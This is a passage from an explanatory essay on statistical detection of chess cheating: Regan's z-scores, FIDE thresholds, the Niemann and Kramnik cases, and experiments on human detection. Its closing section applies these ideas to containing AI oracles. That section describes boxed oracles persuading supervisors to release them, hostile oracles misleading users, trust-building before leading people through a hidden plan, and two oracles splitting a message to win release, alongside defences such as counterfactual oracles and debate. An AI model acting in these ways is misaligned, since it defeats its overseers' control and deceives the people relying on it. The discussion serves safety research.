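The same approach works for the size of a player's mistakes. In the position with three legal moves, the basic form gives an expected loss of 0.259 × 0.10 + 0.035 × 0.90, or about 0.058 pawns. Over 200 such positions, the expected total is about 11.5 pawns, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 before any adjustment. A player who lost 4 pawns in total would be about three standard deviations better than expected.

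Regan also counts how often the player chooses a move the engine rates as tied for best, since about 8% to 10% of positions have more than one best move. FIDE combines all three tests into one z-score.

### Intrinsic ratings and artificial players

The model can also estimate a rating from a set of moves. Regan finds the values of s and c that reproduce the player's matches and mistakes, then looks up the corresponding Elo rating. This Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) measures the quality of the moves regardless of who won. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) gives sample size as one reason for using it. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but at 30 relevant moves per game, that makes 1,500 decisions.

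One player's IPR from a single tournament is still very uncertain. For Montreal in 1979, Regan gives Karpov an IPR of 2625 ± 155 and Tal one of 2730 ± 185. The difference is 105 points, but its margin of error is about 240, so the IPRs can't show which of them played better. All the players together had an IPR of 2575 ± 50 and an average Elo rating of 2621.

An IPR calculated from selected moves can also be misleading. At the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which choose the challengers for the world titles, the players' IPR was close to their average rating of 2627. But Regan found that it was well over 3000 for moves made within five seconds and only about 2200 for moves that took at least ten minutes. The gap probably arose because players moved quickly when the right move was clear and slowly when it wasn't. The model only partly adjusts for this difference in difficulty. Regan also warns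 that an IPR may give too much weight to accuracy and too little to the problems a player sets the opponent.

Regan checks the z-scores with artificial players that he calls "Frankenstein players". A program assembles each one from the games of real players with similar ratings and tests it for cheating. If the model is right, about 1 in 44 should have a z-score of at least 2, and about 1 in 741 a score of at least 3. Regan ran millions of these trials, mainly with sets of 4, 9 and 16 games, and used them to set the adjustment for dependence between moves.

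These trials can show that the test rarely flags honest players whose ratings are accurate, but not how many cheats it detects. They also don't cover real players whose ratings are wrong, such as children who have improved quickly. In Regan's figures from 2013, every 100 rating points add about 1.5 percentage points to the expected match rate. A player underrated by 100 points would get about 3 extra matches in 200 moves, which is less than half a standard deviation. In 9,000 moves they would get about 135 extra matches, nearly three standard deviations. Testing more games makes cheating easier to detect, but it also makes an honest, underrated player look more suspicious.

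### What a z-score of 4 means

About 1 in 31,574 honest performances reaches a z-score of 4. The probability that a player with such a score is honest also depends on the base rate, the share of players who cheat, so the score alone doesn't show that the player is almost certainly cheating.

Among 100,000 honest performances, about three reach z = 4 by chance. Suppose 1 player in 10,000 cheats, and every cheat reaches z = 4. A group of 100,000 players then includes 10 cheats and about 3.2 honest players with that score, so the chance that a player with that score is guilty is 10/13.2, or about 76%. If 1 player in 50 cheats, there are 2,000 cheats and still about three honest players with that score, so the chance of guilt is above 99%.

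These base rates are close to Regan's estimates of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for in-person chess and 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 for online chess. Nobody can measure the true rates directly, because cheats who are never caught aren't recorded as cheats.

The assumption that every cheat reaches z = 4 is also optimistic, since a player who uses an engine for only a few moves may score much lower. The table shows how the chance of guilt changes if only a tenth of cheats reach z = 4.

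| Share of players who cheat | z = 4, all cheats reach it | z = 4, a tenth reach it | z = 5, all cheats reach it | z = 5, a tenth reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 24% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 86% | 39% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 99.8% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Regan argues that the share of cheats the test catches doesn't affect the odds of guilt. If the test catches only a tenth of them, he reasons, an honest player is generally also a tenth as likely to get z = 4. This seems to be a mistake, because by definition 1 honest performance in 31,574 reaches z = 4, however many cheats do. In his example with a 2% base rate, if the test caught only a tenth of cheats, the odds of guilt would be 60 to 1 instead of 600 to 1. That is a probability of about 98%, below the 99% he considers necessary for a finding of guilt.

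A high score can also be weaker evidence of cheating when the player was tested because of a strong result. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan estimates that the online magazine *The Week in Chess* publishes games from about 1,000 performances a week. With that many, some honest player should reach z = 3 by chance in most weeks, and z = 4 about every seven months. That player's rivals are likely to notice and ask for a test. The high score then partly reflects the same unusually good week that prompted the test.

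An accuser can also choose which games to test. A nine-game tournament contains 21 runs of at least four consecutive games. If the accuser tests all of them and reports only the highest score, an honest player could reach z = 4 as often as once in about 1,500 tournaments.

Several high scores in the same event can show that somebody cheated without showing who. In Regan's example, three players in a 500-player tournament each have a z-score of 3.54, which 1 honest player in 5,000 would reach. He adds the scores and divides by the square root of 3, which gives z = 6.13 and odds of over a billion to one against this happening by chance. Those odds are far too high, because the three players were the most suspicious of 500 and not chosen in advance. The chance that at least three of 500 honest players would reach 3.54 is about 1 in 6,500. That is still strong evidence of cheating, but Regan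 says the confidence would remain "astronomical" even after allowing for the number of players.

### Screening tests, full tests and FIDE's thresholds

Regan's system has a quick screening test and a slower full test. The screening test counts how often a player's moves match the engine's, measures the average loss, and compares both figures with the averages for the player's rating. It normally covers moves 9 to 60 and doesn't consider how difficult the positions were. Regan says that officials with access to a fast server can have the results within an hour of the games finishing.

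Screening scores work like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 is a reason to watch a player more closely, and 70 may justify a full test. Regan used this scale instead of z-scores partly to remind people that a screening result isn't a verdict. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75, five standard deviations above expectation, while earning only 4 of 9 possible points.

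The full test uses the probability of every move in every position and takes hours of computing per game. Its most common result is that the player had more forced or clear-cut moves than usual. Players with screening scores above 65 often have completely normal z-scores. Regan has resisted making the full test instantly available at tournaments because he wants to discourage officials from rushing to judgement.

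FIDE's *Annex 34*, a committee's proposal for the two tests, recommended giving arbiters online access to the screening tool. It also called for published, peer-reviewed methods with a documented error rate. According to Regan, FIDE still hadn't set up the tool's server by 2025.

In 2013, Regan proposed a z-score of 5.00 as the threshold for acting on statistics alone, but considered 4.75 or 4.50 possible. He suggested 3.00 as enough to support other evidence. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) adopted 5.00 for in-person chess but required only 2.50 in support of other evidence. The rules that have applied since November 2024 are:

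| Evidence | z-score required | Honest performances that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | about 1 in 94,000 |
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Statistics with other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 161 |

In 2025, FIDE's Council approved further changes to the fair-play rules, which FIDE (2025) lists as covering definitions, finances and titles.

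If a player's score exceeds the threshold for a case based on statistics alone, FIDE presumes that they cheated unless they prove their innocence. FIDE estimates that a score of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play online. These odds are meant to satisfy the Court of Arbitration for Sport, whose standard of "comfortable satisfaction" FIDE interprets as 99% to 99.9% confidence. The odds would be lower if many online cheats score below 4.25.

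The z-score threshold of 2.50 is reasonable only when the other evidence is strong. Suppose arbiters find a phone on a player during a game and think this makes it 50% likely that the player cheated. If every cheater reaches 2.50, a score that high raises the probability to about 99.4%. If the other evidence is an opponent's vague suspicion, which makes cheating 1% likely, the same score raises it to about 62%.

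### What Chess.com and Lichess disclose

Online platforms can use more than the moves. They can record how long a player takes over each one, where the player clicks, and whether the player switches to another window. Regan shows how to combine a z-score for the quality of the moves with one for this behaviour. If both are 3.5 and they are independent, the combined score is

z = (3.5 + 3.5)/√2 = 4.95

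An honest player would reach this about once in 2.7 million performances if the two scores were independent, but they may not be. A player who gets a series of easy positions may play both accurately and at a suspiciously steady speed.

*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* describes a team of more than 30 people who look for signs of cheating across hundreds of factors. They also run simulations on millions of moves and games to find the limits of human play. According to *Fair Play And Cheat-Detection*, a program estimates the probability that a player had engine help, and specialists review its report before closing an account. Chess.com keeps its full set of measures secret, which makes them harder to evade but also prevents outsiders from checking how often the system is wrong.

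Chess.com closes so many accounts that even a very low error rate would affect many people. It closes more than 100,000 a month for fair-play violations, about 0.3% of its monthly active users, according to TarjeiJS in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports 123,000 closures in August of that year, including 16 accounts of titled players. If 99.5% of those closures were correct, the confidence level Regan prefers, about 615 honest people would have lost their accounts that month.

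Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its software, including a neural network called Irwin that helps its moderators find cheats. Irwin learned from accounts that Lichess had already classified as cheating or honest. A detector trained this way can get very good at finding the kinds of cheating that people caught before. But 95% agreement with past decisions wouldn't show how many cheats both the moderators and the program had missed.

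*Checkmate or Cheat?*, a post on Lichess's blog platform, reports that the site flagged 61,000 accounts for cheating in 2022 and 72,000 in 2023. The post concludes that cheating is increasing, but better detection or more players could also explain the rise.

### Alternatives to Regan's model

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) lists several other approaches. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise cheating, calculated the probability of long streaks, and used a player's draw rate as a warning sign. They can also compare a suspected player's moves with those of a program that imitates people, such as Maia. The program could imitate players with the same rating, or the suspected player, based on their earlier games.

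A program like Maia could help where Regan's model is weakest. His model gives similar probabilities to two moves with the same engine evaluation, even if one is an obvious recapture and the other is a strange retreat that hardly anyone would consider. Maia could flag the retreat as much more suspicious. Regan says he has accepted a less sensitive model because he can explain it and it is harder to fool than a neural network.

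A cheat could take the engine's advice in hard positions and deliberately play worse in easy ones, so that the total number of engine matches and the average loss both looked normal. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, try to detect this by using the order of the moves, which affects neither figure. They measure how a player's accuracy changes as the positions become harder or easier.

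One method plots each game as a path on a graph, with position difficulty on one axis and move quality on the other. An honest player tends to play worse as positions get harder, so the path mostly runs back and forth along a sloping line and encloses almost no area on average. If move quality rises shortly after difficulty does, the path forms loops in a consistent direction. The area inside these loops, counted as positive or negative by direction, is the main sign of cheating.

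In simulated games, the method detected almost none of the players with subtle help and 98% of those with blatant help. It didn't flag a simulated player as accurate as Carlsen. But the simulated cheats, as Turk and Polson describe them, make an especially good move one turn after a hard position. A real cheat would more naturally use the engine in the hard position itself, so difficulty and quality would rise on the same turn. The path would then run along a line sloping the other way, and the enclosed area would again be close to zero. A simple correlation between difficulty and quality might catch this kind of cheating better.

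If officials calculate a new z-score after every round, an honest player has more chances to exceed the threshold by luck. Turk and Polson address this with a running score that starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 if the player is honest. The probability that an honest player's score ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however often officials check it.

Cheats who use less help take longer to detect. If the natural logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.5 per game, the score will take about 14 games to reach 1,000, which is longer than most tournaments. Officials could still use Regan's model with this method, because its move probabilities can serve as the description of honest play that the running score requires.

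## Cheating cases and the errors of detection

In the two best-known cases of grandmasters cheating at in-person events, the decisive evidence involved a phone. The French federation accused its own player Sébastien Feller of cheating at the 2010 Chess Olympiad after finding incriminating messages on a phone, and FIDE later banned him. Igor Rausis, whose rating had climbed to almost 2700 in his late fifties, admitted using a phone during a game in Strasbourg in 2019. FIDE banned him for six years and revoked his grandmaster title (Keren, 2026, *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*).

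A rating of almost 2700 at that age is rare enough to attract attention, but it took the phone and the confession to show how the player got it. Confirmed cases like these are useful for testing statistical methods because researchers know the player cheated. But they probably make the methods look better than they are, since cheats who use very little help are less likely to be caught.

### The Niemann affair

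In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament. He gave no reason at first. According to The Conversation's *Chess: how to spot a potential cheat*, he later said he believed that Niemann had continued to cheat recently. Niemann admitted that he had sometimes cheated online but denied ever cheating at an in-person tournament.

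Carlsen's evidence about the game itself was mostly an impression. In a statement quoted in Nautilus' *The chess cheat in the 21st century*, he said Niemann "wasn't tense or even fully concentrating on the game in critical positions" while outplaying him. A world champion's impression is some evidence, but nobody knows how often honest opponents look equally relaxed, so we can't say how much it should raise the probability of cheating.

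Chess.com then concluded in a 72-page report that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, most recently in 2020, but said it had no direct proof that he had cheated in person. The site could also use computer data that in-person officials don't have. Regan tested Niemann's in-person games from about the previous two years and found that his moves were within the range expected for his rating.

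These findings are compatible, since Niemann could have cheated online at 17 and played honestly in person at 19. Someone who has cheated online is presumably more likely than other players to cheat in person, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much more likely.

None of this evidence could settle what happened in the game against Carlsen. *Chess cheating* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, points out that top players usually choose one of the best two or three moves anyway, so one game's moves can prove very little. Suppose a game has 30 relevant moves and an honest grandmaster would match the engine on 58% of them. A player who matched it on all 30 would have 12.6 more matches than expected. With the usual reduction for dependence between moves, that gives a z-score of about 4.1. FIDE requires 5.00 to convict on statistics alone, so even a perfect match rate in such a game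 wouldn't be enough.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for slander, libel and an unlawful boycott. Oxera's *Computer move* noted that a trial would have had to address whether detection algorithms identify cheats accurately. But a federal judge dismissed the case before trial in June 2023, without deciding whether Niemann had cheated, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again and stood by its report. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

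### Why occasional help is hard to detect

Regan's result makes it unlikely that Niemann had used an engine heavily in in-person games for two years. It is much weaker evidence against his having had help with a few moves, because the unassisted moves would dilute their effect on the result.

In the earlier example of a z-score, the model expects a player to match the engine on 110 of 200 moves, with an adjusted standard deviation of about 7.3. If the player has help on every move and always follows it, there will be 200 matches, or 90 more than expected, and the z-score will be 90/7.3, or about 12.3. If the player has help on only a share f of the moves, chosen without regard to difficulty, the expected excess falls to 90 × f. The average z-score is then

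z = 12.3 × f

The z-score also grows with the square root of the number of moves, so when the share of assisted moves halves, officials need four times as many moves to get the same score. The table assumes that cheats' scores vary about as much as honest players' scores.

| Share of moves assisted | Average z-score in 200 moves | Chance of exceeding 5.00 | Chance of exceeding 2.50 | Moves needed for an average of 5.00 |
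|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1 | 87% | over 99% | 130 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3% | 72% | 530 |
| 10% | 1.2 | under 0.01% | 10% | 3,300 |
| 5% | 0.6 | under 0.01% | 3% | 13,200 |

At 30 relevant moves per game, 3,300 moves is 110 games, or about two years of play for a busy professional. The 13,200 moves in the last row would take almost nine years.

More games don't fully solve the problem, because they also make honest, underrated players look more suspicious. Cheating on 5% of moves raises a player's match rate by about 2.25 percentage points, roughly as much as being underrated by 150 rating points, so an investigator couldn't tell the two apart from match rates alone.

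The calculation somewhat understates the chance of detection, because some assisted moves are more revealing than others. A move that the player had only a 20% chance of finding alone adds 0.8 to the expected excess, compared with 0.45 for an average move in this example. Regan's full test also uses the size of the player's mistakes. But neither would be enough to detect a player who had help on two or three moves in a tournament.

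Such rare help can still matter. In Keren's simulated games between engines, a few interventions by a stronger engine could change results substantially. People might gain less than a program. In an experiment described below, players who knew they would receive engine moves played worse than usual on their other moves. David Smerdon, the grandmaster and economist who led the experiment, thinks they were distracted and felt a little guilty.

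A normal z-score therefore does little to clear someone suspected of occasional cheating. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a player had help on a tenth of their moves, and the player then scores below 2.50. Nine out of ten such cheats would also score below 2.50, so the probability of guilt falls only to about 9%. If officials had instead suspected help on half the moves, the same score would have almost ruled it out.

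The same arithmetic applies to advice. An adviser who deliberately gives one bad answer in a hundred is hard to distinguish from one who occasionally makes an honest mistake.

### Accusations based on a winning streak

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, has made many public claims about suspicious play online. In November 2023 he questioned a streak in which Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 three-minute games on Chess.com. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024), Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov calculated how likely such a streak was.

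Nakamura's rating on the site was about 3300 and his opponents averaged 2933, which gives him about an 89% chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 = 2.9%

Maharaj and colleagues accuse Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. Calculating the second probability requires a base rate, and they used the former world champion Viswanathan Anand's guess that 1 player in 10,000 cheats online. They also assumed that a cheat would certainly produce the streak. If an innocent player would produce it with probability 0.0286, the odds of innocence are 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, a probability of about 99.65%. If 1 player in 500 cheats, the probability of innocence falls to 93.5%.

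The conclusion depends heavily on that guess. If 1 in 50 players cheats, the upper end of Regan's estimate for online chess, the same calculation gives only a 58% probability that Nakamura is innocent. Top players with reputations to lose may be much less likely to cheat than the average user, but nobody has measured how often they do.

Nakamura's better defence was that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reply that this objection violates the likelihood principle, under which the strength of evidence doesn't depend on why someone stopped collecting it. But Kramnik singled out this streak because it was extreme, which is different from deciding when to stop collecting games. A long enough record will usually contain an extreme streak.

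There are 76 separate blocks of 46 games in 3,500. If Nakamura had an 89% chance of winning each game, the probability that at least one block would contain 45 or more wins is about 93%. Streaks that cross from one block into the next would raise this figure, and games against stronger opponents would lower it. Nakamura would therefore probably have had such a streak at some point without cheating, so finding one is almost no evidence against him. Even if 1 in 50 players cheated, he would be about 98% likely to be innocent.

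Kramnik's later targets included the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, whom he accused of cheating online in 2024. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. *FIDE дисквалифицировала шахматиста Крамника за слова о Народицком* (Казаков, 2026) reports that in his last broadcast, a few days before his death, Naroditsky said Kramnik was trying to destroy his career. It also reports that Naroditsky's blood contained several drugs. Some people on social media blamed Kramnik for the death. FIDE's summary of its later decision against Kramnik does not connect him to the death.

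FIDE filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, and its ethics commission ruled on July 3, 2026. According to FIDE, the commission found him responsible for bullying and cyberbullying, psychological abuse, failing to cooperate with its fair-play investigators, and making false or unjustified public accusations. It dismissed other charges, including dishonesty and damaging FIDE's reputation. It banned him from FIDE competitions for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community.

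The commission objected to Kramnik publicly linking named players with cheating before any official body had verified the suspicion. It didn't rule on whether his statistical method works, because he hadn't fully disclosed it. Even a good method would flag some honest players, and publishing their names would do most of the harm to them before anyone had investigated further.

Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for December 4, 2026. He also said in September that he was suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). No outcome of the hearing seems to have been reported by December 5.

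### How well people recognise engine play

Two experiments by Smerdon and his student Jordan von Hippel suggest that people are poor at recognising engine play, though Carlsen and Kramnik might be expected to recognise it because they are among the strongest players in history.

In the first, eight players of club to master strength played 56 games online without knowing who their opponents were. Before each round, the researchers privately told some players that they would receive engine suggestions during the game, which they could use or ignore. After the tournament, each player could accuse any opponent of being a designated cheat in a particular game. Players gained a point for a correct accusation and lost a point for a false one. A cheat lost 1.5 points if their opponent correctly accused them. The players earned money for each point.

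PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the players' accusations were right. Smerdon compares this with the 50% expected by chance. But the players chose whom to accuse, and the scoring made an accusation worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. The 69% therefore describes their most confident suspicions and does not measure how many cheats they missed.

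Neither the number of engine moves an opponent played nor the difference in ratings made players more suspicious. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Smerdon suspects that players were blaming others for their own bad play. Players who believed they had faced a cheat also played worse for the rest of the tournament, so a mistaken suspicion can harm the person who holds it as well as the person accused.

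The second experiment was an online test based on the same games. The researchers selected 72 cases, each one player's side of a game, with a balance of cheating and honest play (von Hippel, *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*). Participants each judged seven cases. They saw the players' approximate ratings and graphs of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move, and they could analyse the games with their own engine.

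More than 10,000 people tried the test, and the more than 4,000 who verified their ratings were right about 54% of the time. Stronger players did better, but experience mattered more. Even people who had played for over ten years were right only 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the highest-rated players in the world, got three out of seven. With about 28,000 judgements, 54% is almost certainly better than guessing on these games, but it is far too low to justify an accusation.

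Forty-five people got all seven right. That doesn't show that they had a special talent, because about 31 people in 4,000 would do so by tossing a coin.

The test was harder than real detection because officials can study many games by the same player, but easier because roughly half the cases involved cheating. Suppose an experienced player is right 58% of the time about both cheats and honest players, and judges 5,000 in-person players, one of whom is a cheat. They would wrongly suspect about 2,100 honest people and still have a 42% chance of missing the cheat.

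In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested whether people can tell when their opponent is an engine playing every move. Each of 24 players, with an average online rating of 1564, played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents: a person, Maia, a weakened version of Stockfish and Stockfish at full strength. The opponent always took about ten seconds per move, so players could not use thinking time to identify an engine.

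| Opponent | Games in which players judged it human | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 of 48 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 of 48 | 31% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 of 48 | 63% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 of 48 | 75% |

The players were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. They judged Maia, which imitates human play, to be human almost exactly as often as they did the real person. Stronger players seemed more likely to make this mistake, but also better at recognising full-strength Stockfish. With only 24 players, neither pattern was statistically significant.

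The players often read the same evidence in opposite ways. Some took a simple mistake as a sign of a human, while others took it as a sign of an engine set to a low level. In 14 of the 48 games against the person, the players decided they had been playing a machine.

Eisma and colleagues warn that the players may have judged their opponents by strength rather than style. The human opponent and Maia were both weaker than most participants, and full-strength Stockfish was far stronger. Someone who called every opponent who beat them an engine would have done well at identifying Stockfish. In a real tournament, that rule would lead people to accuse anyone who played unusually well against them, much as Smerdon's players did after blundering.

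### Why organisers also search players

A physical search avoids the problem of diluted evidence, because a phone is just as easy to find on a player who used it for two moves as on one who used it for forty. The search also works however strong the engine is. Regan told the Los Angeles Times, in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), that ordinary code on a smartphone "can destroy any human player on the planet". *Cheating at chess not again* (2022) points out that anyone cheating in person has to consult a program without being noticed. Officials therefore usually have something to find.

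Searches can also prevent cheating. After Carlsen withdrew from the Sinquefield Cup in 2022, the organisers delayed the live broadcast by 15 minutes and checked players more thoroughly. Organisers can apply such measures to everyone without accusing any particular player.

Statistical and physical evidence are most useful together. A player who gets help on 50 of 200 moves has a 3% chance of scoring above 5.00, but a 72% chance of scoring above 2.50, the threshold FIDE requires if officials have also found a phone. An honest player who forgot to leave a phone outside would rarely reach 2.50, so the statistics also help protect players who make that mistake.

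In online games, officials usually can't search the player's room, so they have to rely much more on moves, timing and computer data. An innocent player also has fewer ways to prove that nobody was helping. Kramnik's accusations against Nakamura and Naroditsky were about online games.

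## What chess suggests for containing an AI oracle

Tournament officials search players for phones because it is easier to block communication with an engine than to tell from the moves whether a player is cheating. The oldest proposal for a safe oracle would also restrict communication, by sealing the AI inside a computer so that it could affect the world only by answering questions.

### Confinement to answering questions

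An oracle in a sealed computer can still influence people through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a simple model in which the oracle receives a question and chooses one of its possible outputs. The model assumes that at least one output would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will choose such an output, however well the developers have sealed the computer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make these pessimistic assumptions deliberately, because a design that is safe with an extremely capable oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. They also mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the oracle player often persuaded the supervisor to release it.

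LessWrong's overview page *Oracle AI* summarises an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system built to answer questions could have a reason to take over resources outside its box, even if nobody gave it any aim except accuracy. Few of the many possible beliefs about any question are correct, so a system that reliably picks the correct ones is in effect pursuing a goal, and more computing power would help it do so.

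Chess engines are a partial counterexample. Stockfish would play better with more processors, but it doesn't try to get them, because it searches only chess moves and no chess move adds a processor. So being very good at answering questions doesn't by itself give a system wider goals. But a general oracle would have a model of people and computers as well as of its subject, so its search for a good answer could include the answer's effects on them.

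Chess also shows that an adviser can do a lot of harm while fully confined. The liars in the Deception Chess games could only send chat messages, but one of them got a beginner to make a move that lost his queen.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design removes the oracle's incentive to influence its readers by rewarding it only when it has none. It works as follows:

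1. The user asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle records its answer.
3. A random event, which the oracle can't predict, decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of this might be 1%.
4. If the answer survives, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows people the answer.
5. If the event erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

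If F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is

reward = I × −(F − o)²

where I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, if nobody reads the answer, the share price is equally likely to be 90 or 110. After an erasure, an answer of 100 scores −100 for certain, while an answer of 110 scores 0 or −400, which averages −200. The oracle does best by giving the average price in a world where nobody reads its answer. A message that persuaded its readers to release it would earn nothing, because they would see it only after the reward was already fixed at zero.

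This also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, what happens in the actual world no longer affects the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a simulation of 26 companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would do better to predict 10.5, because the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, which is the profit if nobody reads the prediction, even though the company makes 7.8 if people do.

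*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of a future risk should ideally turn out wrong because people read it and prevent the harm. It also describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the oracle's planning model.

Ordinary chess engines have a similar safeguard by accident. AlphaZero's reward in training depended on the results of games against itself, so influencing a person who later read its recommendations couldn't increase that reward. The drawback is also similar. Stockfish's recommendations don't depend on how well the player will follow them up, which is why weaker players did better with the human-aware moves of Narayanan and colleagues. A counterfactual oracle's answer likewise can't depend on what its readers will do with it.

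The design also works only for questions that a machine can score without anyone reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle will give useful information about whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. A program could play an erased chess move and let an engine finish the game, but a government would have to carry out an economic plan that none of its members had read. The oracle would learn slowly too, because it gets feedback only from erased answers. At an erasure rate of 1%, it would have to answer 50,000 questions to learn from 500.

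All of this assumes that the oracle's only goal is to maximize its reward. The hostile oracle that Miller and colleagues proposed aims to make the advisee lose, so a reward of zero would not stop it from giving bad advice.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can tell them:

1. The developers write a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or the names of some companies.
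2. The oracle picks one answer from the list.
3. People read the answer and act on it.
4. They observe the result and reward the oracle for that answer alone.
5. The episode ends before they ask anything else.

If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the reward could be

reward = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 11 companies, the best choice earns 1, the sixth best 0.5 and the worst 0.

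An oracle's answer can affect the result because people read it. If investors rush to buy whichever company the oracle names, the oracle can make almost any company the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For harder questions, such as which research project deserves money, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

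A chess recommendation is a low-bandwidth answer. Choosing one of 30 legal moves conveys log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose in one example that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. A chess move could not persuade anyone to release a program, but it can lose the game. The player could remove the losing moves from the list only by knowing which they were, and would then have little need for the adviser. Limiting an oracle to a fixed list of answers therefore doesn't protect people from following a harmful one, even if it protects them from messages that are dangerous to read.

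Expert chess players benefited from a signal that only marked a moment as important, so even a single bit can matter a great deal. An oracle could mislead a player who had come to rely on this signal by deliberately withholding it at the decisive moment.

Some critics argue that a yes/no oracle could pass on an entire dangerous plan, because any plan can be written as ones and zeros and each answer can convey one of them. A plan of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 answers. The oracle could answer honestly for years to win trust, then lead people through the plan step by step without their seeing where it was going.

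A user who wanted a harmful program might ask 8,000 questions of the form "Is the next bit a 1?", and the yes/no limit would only slow them down. A possible safeguard is to fix all the questions in advance and reset the oracle after each answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design has a similar safeguard, since an oracle rewarded only for its current answer has no reason to use it to set up a later one.

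These replies are fairly convincing against a plan spread over thousands of answers, but they don't help with a false "yes" to "Is this drug safe?", which needs no long plan.

### Comparing several oracles

A user could ask several oracles the same question and act only when they agree. As with chess engines, agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the oracles make the same mistakes.

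*SLMJury* (2026) measured how much this matters when language models judge whether an answer is correct. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If three judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging their judgments reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls only to 87% of a single judge's. In the tests, the best models mostly made the same mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

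Hostile oracles could also agree on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. If only 5 bits are safe, people might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half could be harmless while the two together form a message that gets both oracles released. People can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before running the second oracle, but only if half an answer can be checked by itself.

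Comparing oracles can even undermine the counterfactual design. If people ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, the first may predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

### Debate between two AIs

Instead of hoping that two oracles will agree, people can reward them for exposing each other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose the following game:

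1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both train to win.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best strategy. Once the AI is trained, people could ask it for answers without holding a debate each time.

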